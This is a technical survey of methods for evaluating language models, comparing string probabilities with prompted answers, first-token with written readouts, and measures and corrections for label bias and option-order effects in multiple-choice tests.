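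In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested whether instruction tuning changes how string probabilities compare with prompted answers. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with about 7 billion parameters. The hardest pairs reversed who did what, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People ranked 95% of these pairs correctly. Ranking by string probability was correct for 71% to 82% of them, depending on the model, but Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt.

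Mistral was the exception. Instruction tuning lowered its accuracy on these pairs from 82% to 73% when measured by string probabilities, but the tuned model scored 84% when a prompt asked which sentence was more plausible. With another prompt that also asked about plausibility, it scored 50%, so testers using different prompts could have reached very different conclusions about what the model knew.

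Direct measurement also requires a choice of which words to score. Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which make sense only after a context such as "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the scored words after that context than after an unrelated one about the girl. The models passed 90% to 99% of the items when only a key word such as "beak" was scored, but 76% to 84% when the whole sentence was scored. Once the odd word had appeared, the models could predict the rest of the sentence fairly well, which diluted the effect of the context.

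### When asking works better

Measuring string probabilities directly loses its advantage over prompting in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with string probabilities, while larger ones did better with prompts. Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about individual items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

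Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's replies report on its own probabilities. If they do, the replies should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The replies contained information about grammar but showed no such advantage, so there was no evidence of special access to the model's own probabilities. A correct reply and a correct probability ranking are therefore partly separate pieces of evidence.

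The newest comparison involves meaning more directly, because emphasis can change whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave her teacher only a book, and also gave a friend a book, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, wrote 282 pairs that differ only in which word is emphasized, and marked the emphasis with capitals, bold, italics and other common formats. The paper tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

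Each pair appeared in both orders, and the model passed if:

log P(A | good sentence is A) + log P(B | good sentence is B) > log P(B | good sentence is A) + log P(A | good sentence is B)

A constant preference for the letter A adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels out. This rule therefore credits a model for ranking the sentences correctly even if it would choose A both times.

Comparing the string probabilities of paired sentences beat chance in all 17 models and beat prompting in the small ones. But the three best results came from asking larger models to choose between the sentences, with Gemma 4 31B reaching 95.3%. Yes/No questions about single sentences did much worse. Pasternak suggests that comparing string probabilities is noisy because models rarely add bold or capitals unprompted, which makes both sentences in a pair improbable as output. That improbability matters less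 when the sentences are already in the prompt.

He tested that explanation by replacing the usual formats with random strings of punctuation, which models are unlikely to write. Performance fell more with string probabilities than with choice prompts, and the number of cases where a choice prompt significantly outperformed string probabilities rose from five to twelve. This supports the explanation, though only for one kind of sentence.

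Small models can also appear to do better when prompted than when measured by string probabilities, but the reason may be the design of the test. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted Hu and Levy's method to implicatures such as the step from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". Cho tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words. Prompts mostly scored higher than string probabilities. However, the string-probability method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent". The extra word "not" makes the first sentence less probable regardless of what came before, and Cho describes no correction for this.

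Some of the high prompted scores are also hard to interpret. When choosing between two readings, the Qwen2 models often drew the implicature at a rate near 100% for all 60 word pairs. People, by contrast, readily infer "not all" from "some" but infer "not hot" from "warm" much less often. In the prompts Cho describes, the implicature is always option 1, so a model that favoured "1" would produce the same result.

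*Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that string probabilities cannot measure every kind of language processing, so some tasks have to be tested with prompts. In its tests of how models work out what an expression refers to, most models came closest to human behaviour with a Yes/No prompt, the format that did worst in Pasternak's tests.

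### First tokens and written answers

Testers who use option letters usually compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply and ignore everything else. This works if the model begins with a letter. But if its most likely first word is "Sure", the four letters share the small probability that is left, and the most likely letter may not be the one the model goes on to choose. This method also assigns the model a letter even if it would refuse to answer.

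In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token answers of six chat models differed from their written answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two differed 51.4% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, whose accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written text. For the second version of Mistral 7B, they differed on only 10.2% of questions, and the two accuracies were almost equal. Asking for a single letter didn't solve the problem, and showing the format with a dummy example that ended "Answer: C" made it worse. On opinion questions, the first-token readout then gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

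Marking written answers can introduce errors. On the opinion questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies, while a small model trained for the task did so in 99%. Rigid matching can also make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which readout is more consistent when the options are reordered. They shuffled each question's options several times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two.

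| Model | First token | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than first-token answers in three models and equally stable in Mistral, whose first tokens nearly always matched its text. Refusals explain some of this stability, because a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one section on moral scenarios. But Gemma's written answers were also much more stable, even though it rarely answered outside the listed options. On the earlier study's opinion questions, however, Mixtral, a larger model from the makers of Mistral, gave more consistent first-token answers than written ones.

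These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the mismatch may be much larger or smaller in current ones. The cause is still relevant wherever a tester reads only the first token. A partial fix is to begin the model's reply with "My answer is", so that a label naturally comes next. Song and colleagues did this, as did Pasternak. A tester can also compare the two readouts on a sample of items and rely on the written text if they often disagree.

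### Testing without probabilities

Many of these methods require probabilities that companies no longer provide. OpenAI stopped returning the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. It later shut off access to two of the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues had tested, so nobody can repeat those results exactly. By 2025, Song and colleagues could not get the scores they needed from most commercial models.

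A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can't calculate whole-string scores or PMI, but can still collect written answers. If the service allows random sampling from the model's own distribution, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the replies. If the model answers Yes with probability 0.90 to one Nadia sentence and 0.70 to the other, 100 replies to each would include about 90 and 70 Yes answers. The standard error of this 20-point difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the effect of changing "managed" to "failed" would be clear.

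Counting replies works poorly when a model is nearly certain. Suppose the probabilities of Yes for the two sentences are 0.999 and 0.98. The log-odds differ by about 3.0, more than twice as much as in the original example, so the model is responding strongly to the verb. But 100 replies to each sentence would contain, on average, 0.1 No answers for the first and 2 for the second. The tester would probably conclude that the verb makes no difference, and would need many more replies to detect the effect reliably.

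With a reasoning model, each reply should include new reasoning. Counting the answers then estimates each answer's probability averaged over reasoning texts, which is what matters if people will use the model that way. The count doesn't show how the model would have answered without reasoning, and repeating long replies is expensive. Minimal pairs and reversed option orders still work, since they require only a record of which answer the model chose. To study the probabilities themselves, researchers need open models, and their findings may not hold for closed ones.

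## Preferences for particular labels

A model with a label bias favours one answer regardless of the item. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, found label bias in every setting they examined, across 279 tasks and ten models. If only accuracy is measured, a biased model can look the same as one that can't do the task, as in the earlier example of Nadia and the safe.

### Four items, one answer

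Suppose a test has four items, each followed by a question about whether the event happened:

| Sentence | P(Yes) | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Omar remembered to lock the door. | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Lena failed to catch the train. | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| Juan forgot to post the letter. | 0.60 | No | Yes |

The model answers Yes to all four items and gets two right. But P(Yes) is higher for the two items whose correct answer is Yes than for the other two, so any cut-off between 0.70 and 0.80 would classify all four correctly.

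The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this ranking without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen Yes item has a higher P(Yes) than a randomly chosen No item. Here both Yes items (0.90 and 0.80) have a higher P(Yes) than both No items (0.70 and 0.60), so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose instead that the Yes items had 0.90 and 0.60, and the No items 0.80 and 0.70. The model would still answer Yes four times and score 50%, but only two of the four pairs would be in the right order, so the AUC would be 0.5 and no cut-off would get every item right.

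Real models can behave like the one in the table. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, by having it check 1,200 conclusions against a list of premises. Half followed from the premises, and half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. The model answered Yes every time, yet the difference between its scores for Yes and No ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. These differences were centred 4.6 standard deviations on the Yes side of the cut-off. Choosing a new cut-off using only arguments of other forms raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

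Villuri and colleagues also found a task that the model seemed unable to do. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On long paths, the AUC was only 0.54, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached just 0.58, so shifting the cut-off could not have helped much.

Much larger models can also rank items well but rarely assign one of the labels. In Laubrock's pilot work on German chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

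### How to measure it

One measure of label bias compares how often the model gives each answer with how often that answer is right. This is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over labels of |share of the model's answers − share of right answers|

In the four-item test, the model always answers Yes, but Yes is correct for only half of the items. The distance is therefore ½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5, the maximum for two equally common labels. The maximum for three equally common labels is 0.67.

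This distance depends only on totals, so a model that answered No to both Yes items and Yes to both No items would have a distance of 0 and an accuracy of 0%. The distance also does not distinguish bias from inability, since it is 0.5 for both versions of the four-item test. A tester also needs the AUC or a similar measure.

Reif and Schwartz use two other measures. The first, their bias score, applies the same formula to the model's average probabilities instead of its answers, and compares them with an even split. In the table, P(Yes) averages 0.75, so the bias score is 0.25. The second, the relative standard deviation, is the standard deviation of the accuracies on each label divided by overall accuracy. The model gets 100% of the Yes items and 0% of the No items right, so the standard deviation and overall accuracy are both 0.5, and the relative standard deviation is 1.

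The two measures can give very different results. A model that gave Yes a probability of 0.55 on every item would have a bias score of only 0.05, but it would always answer Yes, so its relative standard deviation would again be 1. In Reif and Schwartz's experiments, instruction tuning made accuracy more even across labels but often moved average probabilities further from an even split. With no examples or only two, the relative standard deviation for Llama 2 models was at least 0.6. On a balanced two-label test with 60% accuracy, a value of 0.6 means the model gets 96% of the items right for one label and 24% for the other.

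### Comparison with human agreement

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which is called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimated effect size of about 10%. One proposed explanation is that respondents see the questioner as an authority and don't want to contradict them.

Braun tested five models for the same habit, using 3,394 English questions about legal texts, some of them inference tasks. A neutral prompt asked the model to choose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether it disagreed. All five models chose the negative option more often with a plain Yes/No question than with the neutral prompt, by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word No, whether it means agreement or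 disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A more direct test using Braun's counts gives a different result. A consistent model with no preference for Yes or No would answer Yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" for each clause, so half of its answers to these two questions would be Yes. Four of the models leaned towards Yes, as people do, giving that answer 60% to 65% of the time. GPT-4o answered Yes 49% of the time. The shift away from the positive option may have come partly from the neutral prompt, which always listed that option first.

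A preference for the word Yes can also be mistaken for agreement with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, with and without a closing "right?". Some older models agreed slightly more often when the question ended in "right?". Replacing Yes and No with letters removed much of that effect, so part of it was a preference for the word Yes. Many newer models agreed less often after "right?", and they still did when letters replaced Yes and No.

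Response bias can account for most of the apparent differences between models. Personality questionnaires include reversed items, so a talkative person should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I am usually quiet". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that differences between models' answers on such a questionnaire mostly reflected a tendency towards one end of the scale, whereas differences between people's answers mostly reflected the trait.

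### Where the preference comes from

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, distinguish label biases by whether they come from the label names, the rest of the prompt or the subject matter of the items. More than one of these sources can affect the same test.

A model may prefer a label because it is a common word. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 equally common topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Without examples in the prompt, the correlation between a label's frequency and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67, so frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation if the relationship is linear. This preference matters less when the labels are similarly frequent, but testers rarely know exactly how often each one occurred in a model's training text.

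Words typical of a subject can favour a label even when they don't form a sentence. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Most medical writing is about sick people, so ordinary medical words may push the model towards "sick". To measure such effects, they gave the open model GPT-J random English words and then random words from the test's own texts. On a test of hate speech in tweets, the model showed no preference after random English words, but after random words from the tweets it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. It showed no such preference after random words from film reviews.

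Some of that 0.95 may not be bias. About half the tweets were hateful, so a random selection from all of them probably included insults, which are real evidence of hate. But GPT-J's preference for the hateful label also reduced its accuracy, since it classified most of the tweets as hateful. On the tests where subject matter had the largest effect, GPT-J rarely did better than chance.

When labels contain more than one token, their length affects which one the model chooses, as with the two answers in the bulldozer example. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on sorting questions by topic without examples. When they multiplied the token probabilities, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging over tokens spread the answers more evenly but favored labels with predictable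 endings, such as "Business & Finance".

Testers can avoid the problem by using single-token labels. However, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found that shortening labels to one token often lowered classification performance, although the models could still discriminate between classes.

Few-shot prompts add two more sources of bias that zero-shot prompts avoid. Models tend to repeat labels that are frequent among the solved examples, and labels that appear near the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this on factual questions, with four solved examples per prompt. The correct answer matched one of the four example answers for 24.7% of the test questions, but a small GPT-3 model gave one of those answers 50.2% of the time. It overused the answers from the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, and the answer from the last example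 by 16. On the 14-topic test, adding a single solved example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, largely because the model kept repeating that example's label.

On Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompt, where a cut-off of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy, such preferences together shifted the log-odds towards Positive by about 0.75. Positive was therefore likely to be right only when the model gave it odds of roughly two to one or higher.

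### Twelve open models before correction

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured the label preferences of 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families before applying any correction. Each model came in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In every test, each answer option was correct equally often, and the prompts contained an instruction and two solved examples.

The models leaned moderately towards No on Yes/No questions. On natural language inference, where the prompt defined "1" as neutral and "2" as contradiction, they leaned strongly towards "1", and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". Another part of the paper gives "1" a different meaning. Answers to multiple-choice questions were more evenly spread.

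The solved examples don't readily explain these preferences. In the Yes/No prompts, the last example's answer was Yes, so a bias towards recent labels would have favoured Yes. The inference prompt had one entailment example, one contradiction example and no neutral example. The preferences could still depend on the examples in some other way, so they may differ in a zero-shot test.

Larger models and instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B show the effect of tuning, with bias measured by the total variation distance:

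| Test | Base: accuracy (%) | Base: bias | Tuned: accuracy (%) | Tuned: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (Yes/No) | 74.2 | 0.203 | 78.8 | 0.159 |
| bAbI, short stories (Yes/No) | 59.0 | 0.410 | 86.6 | 0.131 |
| COMPS, properties of things (Yes/No) | 79.0 | 0.185 | 86.3 | 0.036 |
| EWoK, everyday knowledge (Yes/No) | 65.9 | 0.305 | 75.0 | 0.122 |
| SNLI, inference (three labels) | 49.0 | 0.333 | 53.4 | 0.305 |
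| MultiNLI, inference (three labels) | 49.2 | 0.331 | 59.7 | 0.221 |

On bAbI, a distance of 0.410 means one label made up 91% of the base model's answers. Tuning reduced the bias in all six tests, but only slightly on SNLI.

Other inference tests show the opposite preference. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that most models used "neutral" too rarely on pairs of mathematical sentences. Llama 3 got only 48% of the neutral pairs right and called 35% of them contradictions. Some of these errors may be real misjudgements of difficult mathematics, but the results show that models do not favour "neutral" on every inference test.

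### Newer models

Label preferences persist in recent models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models without examples and, where possible, without reasoning. Two of the items use the sentence "Savir is probably going to be at the party", from which a model should infer that he might be there but not that he is certain to be there.

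For each model, Hasan and colleagues took the lower of its accuracies on questions whose right answer was Yes and on those whose right answer was No. Only nine models scored above 50% on this measure. However, some of the answers marked as right are doubtful. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't settle whether his coming is probable, yet the key requires Yes to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The questions without negation avoid this problem:

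| Model | Accuracy when Yes is right (%) | Accuracy when No is right (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | +96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | +34.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | +2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0 | 99.3 | −54.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B show almost no preference for either answer here, but the small models have strong preferences, and these differ between models. Even on these questions, only ten of the 29 models exceeded 50% for both answers. A difference between the columns can also reflect reasoning errors instead of a preference for a word. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, may have accepted some tempting but invalid inferences, such as concluding that two events will probably happen together because each is probable.

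In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated such causes in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models judged moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers, so Huang tested them for consistency. He asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action, and varied which answer came first in the prompt. He also replaced Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether a model preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed. He scored each preference from −1 to +1.

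Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.70 towards the word No and almost no preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no pull towards either word in the Yes/No format (−0.03), but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer. A test that only reversed the question would have missed that preference. Every model had at least one measurable bias in every reasoning setting, and the newest models were not consistently the least biased.

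Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall lean on Yes/No questions, including the effect of answer order, was −0.91, and reasoning moved it 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the preference for an answer's position but left the preference for a word largely intact.

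Huang also found that the biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it strongly favored one option. Tests of interpretation would show the same pattern if a preference simply adds to the evidence. Suppose a model has a preference for Yes of 1.5 in log-odds, and the right answer to two items is No. If the evidence is −4 for the first item and −1 for the second, the totals are −2.5 and +0.5, so the model correctly answers No to the first but wrongly answers Yes to the second. A test of clear entailments could therefore fail to reveal a bias that would cause many errors on subtler implicatures.

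## Effects of the order of the options

Multiple-choice tests usually label the options with letters, so the order of the options determines which letter the right answer gets. Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, correctly answered A when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical in that order. But it also answered A when "electrical", "solar" or "light" came first. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) reports that "heat" still received 32% to 44% of the probability in those three orders, so the model's preference for A outweighed considerable evidence for the right answer.

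### Letters, places and close calls

Reordering the options can change a model's answer for several reasons. The model may favor the letter A, whichever option it labels, or the first place in the list, whichever letter appears there. It may also score two options almost equally, so that a slight effect of the order decides between them.

To investigate, a tester can rotate the options, moving the last one to the front each time, until every option has appeared once in every place. Three invented models might respond to the radiator question like this:

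| Options A to D | Goes by content | Always favours A | Wavers between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A (heat) | A (heat) | A (heat) |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | B (heat) | A (electrical) | B (heat) |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | C (heat) | A (solar) | B (electrical) |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | D (heat) | A (light) | D (heat) |

Across the four orders, the model that answers by content chooses each letter once, while the model that favours A chooses A every time and so selects four different options. The model that is unsure of the answer also changes which option it selects, but over many questions its changed answers should spread fairly evenly over the letters unless it also prefers some letters. In practice the causes combine, since a mild letter preference changes the answer only when the model is nearly undecided between options.

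Counting how often a model chooses each letter in a single ordering can mislead, because the right answers may be unevenly distributed among the letters. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from research literature chose D for 22 of 50 questions, which looked like a strong preference. The researchers then asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times. Only four answers were now wrong, so D must have been right for at least 16 questions, and much of the apparent preference came from the answer key. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a similar imbalance in a sample of MMLU exam questions. The right answer to 41 of them was an option like "all of the above", and 37 of those options were at D. Such options are also unsuitable for rotation, since "all of the above" makes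 no sense at the top of a list.

Rotating the options cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because A always labels the first option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two in GPT-3.5-turbo. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of those four accuracies as their measure of bias. On MMLU it was 5.5 percentage points. When they shuffled the letters, labelling the list B, D, A, C for example, it was 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that models' bias is mainly a preference for certain letters rather than positions.

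However, removing the letters also changed how the answer was read from the model, so the letters may not explain the whole drop. Without letters, some open models, including Llama 30B and Falcon-40B, still had a marked preference for certain positions, and the bias of two Llama 2 models on MMLU grew slightly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests how well models answer legal questions from the options alone, found that an option's position mattered more than its letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions, where the content can't favour any option, and found that models differ in how much they rely on the label, the position or the examples in the prompt. They propose giving every option the same label and asking for the full text of the answer.

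This dispute matters to anyone who hopes to remove the bias by changing the labels. Testers who only want to correct scores don't need to settle it, because with the usual labels the two preferences either favour the same option or partly cancel out.

### Flip rate times skew

Ok and colleagues showed that rotating the options splits an uneven use of letters into two parts, the flip rate and the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes across the rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. The pooled spread is the same standard deviation for the answers to all questions.

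The relation between them follows from a short argument, given here for four options:

1. If the chosen option never changes, it appears once at each letter, so the question gives every letter exactly 25% of its answers.
2. A letter's share of all answers is therefore (1 − flip rate) × 0.25 + flip rate × its share among the flipping questions.
3. Subtracting 0.25 leaves flip rate × (its share among the flipping questions − 0.25).
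4. This holds for every letter, so the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose 20 of 100 questions flip, and their answers fall 55% on A and 15% on each of B, C and D. The 80 stable questions contribute 80 answers to each letter. The 20 flipping questions contribute 44 answers to A and 12 to each other letter. In total, A has 124 of the 400 answers, or 31%, and each other letter has 92, or 23%. The calculation gives:

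skew = √((0.30² + 3 × 0.10²) / 4) = 0.173

pooled spread = √((0.06² + 3 × 0.02²) / 4) = 0.035 = 0.20 × 0.173

A very different model can produce the same totals:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of their answers on A | 55% | 35% |
| Share on each of B, C and D | 15% | 21.7% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 124, 92, 92, 92 | 124, 92, 92, 92 |
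| Pooled spread | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The first model seldom changes its answer, but when it does, it heavily favours A. The second changes its answer on most questions and favours A only mildly. A tester who counted only how often each model chose each letter would see no difference between them.

The flip rate and the skew require no answer key, so they can't show whether the answers are right. The identity requires every option to appear equally often in each position. When Ok and colleagues used four random orderings instead, the pooled spread typically differed from the product by about a sixth. Rotation misses some flips. In models they tested on all 24 orderings, an average of 47% of questions flipped, compared with 38% on the four rotations.

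Accuracy limits how many questions can flip. Each flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed the number of options times the error rate. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip.

### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Each question had two, four or ten options, and the model's answer was the letter with the highest next-token probability.

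Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate was lower where accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew's correlation with accuracy was only −0.33. The limit just described would produce some of the flip rate's correlation, but not all of it. With four options, the limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation among those combinations was still −0.88.

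Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two most probable letters were close in probability. The gap between them in the original order distinguished flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85. Low accuracy alone does not explain this. Among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, the gap still distinguished those where the model switched between wrong options from those where it kept to one, with an AUC of 0.76.

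The skew followed the models' letter preferences. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's prior for the letters from 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew after allowing for accuracy, and the answers that flipped tended towards the letters the prior favoured. Dividing out the prior reduced the skew. As a control, they divided out the same prior with its letters scrambled, and the skew increased.

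### Dividing out the letter prior

Zheng and colleagues designed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability a model assigns to a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter multiplied by its debiased probability for the option with that letter.

Suppose a model reads "The new manager is a bulldozer" and has two options. With "strong" as A and "pushes past objections" as B, it gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.90 and B 0.10, so it answers A both times. PriDe works as follows:

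1. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over the orderings. This gives −0.31 for A and −1.61 for B. Each letter has labelled each option once, so the options' contents have affected both averages equally, and only the letter preference remains.
2. Convert the averages back to probabilities that add up to 1. The prior is 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B.
3. Repeat this for a small sample of questions, and average their priors.
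4. Ask each remaining question in one order, divide its letter probabilities by the average prior, and rescale them to add up to 1.

If the average prior matched the prior for this question, "pushes past objections" would get a probability of 0.71 in both orders, and the model would choose it each time.

The correction takes little computation. If the sample is 5% of a test with four options per question, PriDe averages 1.15 model runs per question, compared with four for rotating the options in every question. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated prior was stable for samples between 2% and 20% of the test. A prior estimated on one subject usually worked on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. PriDe requires letter probabilities, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not provide, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers instead.

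PriDe's weakness is that it subtracts the same average preference on every question. If a model's preference for A is weaker than usual on a particular question, PriDe subtracts too much and may push the answer towards B. In Ok and colleagues' tests on questions with at least three options, PriDe stopped the answer from flipping on 3.5% of questions but made it start flipping on 2.7%. It changed where the flipping answers landed much more than how many questions flipped. Batch calibration, which uses the average letter probabilities as the prior, had similar effects.

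### Combining answers over orderings

The other remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and combine the answers by option instead of by letter. A tester can average the probabilities, multiply them or take a majority vote. In the radiator example, averaging would favour "heat", which received substantial probability in every position, while each other option scored well only at A.

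Voting needs no probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. It may also be a better use of money than repeating a prompt with the options in one order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. At the same cost, its verdicts matched people's 62.5% of the time when the samples covered different orders and 60.9% when they all used one order.

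A version that takes less compute, which Ok and colleagues call the reversal product, uses one ordering and its reverse. The tester multiplies each option's probabilities in the two orders and picks the option with the largest product. Pasternak's rule for comparing pairs of emphasized sentences is the same calculation with two options. The calculation fully cancels a constant letter preference when there are two options, but not always when there are four. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for A and D over B and C remains.

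These are average results for questions with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are relative to the uncorrected answers:

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range across letters holding the right answer (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
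| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions answered with the same wrong option every time (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product both roughly halve the effect of moving the right answer from one letter to another. But only the reversal product makes model rankings more stable, because rankings can change only if the models' answers change.

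The last row shows that combining orderings brings out the model's most consistent answer, which may still be a misreading. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option, and in nine out of ten of those cases the model had already chosen that option most often.

Averaging over the four rotations of the options does not remove all order effects. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small Qwen3 models and compared this average with the same average for the reversed list. Averaging raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% in the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% in the larger, but the two averages still disagreed on 19% of questions in the smaller model and 15% in the larger.

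### When stability and accuracy part

Flips and accuracy are closely linked across models, but a method that improves one may not improve the other in a given model. Hanna and Feng tested several ways of answering multiple-choice questions on GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary prompts, 20% to 55% of the MMLU questions flipped.

In one method, the model first wrote an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to an option. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the flip rate from about 20% to 13% without significantly changing accuracy. When a program instead matched the answers by similarity of wording, the order could no longer affect the result, so the flip rate was zero. But accuracy fell sharply, because the model's answers often used different words from the correct option.

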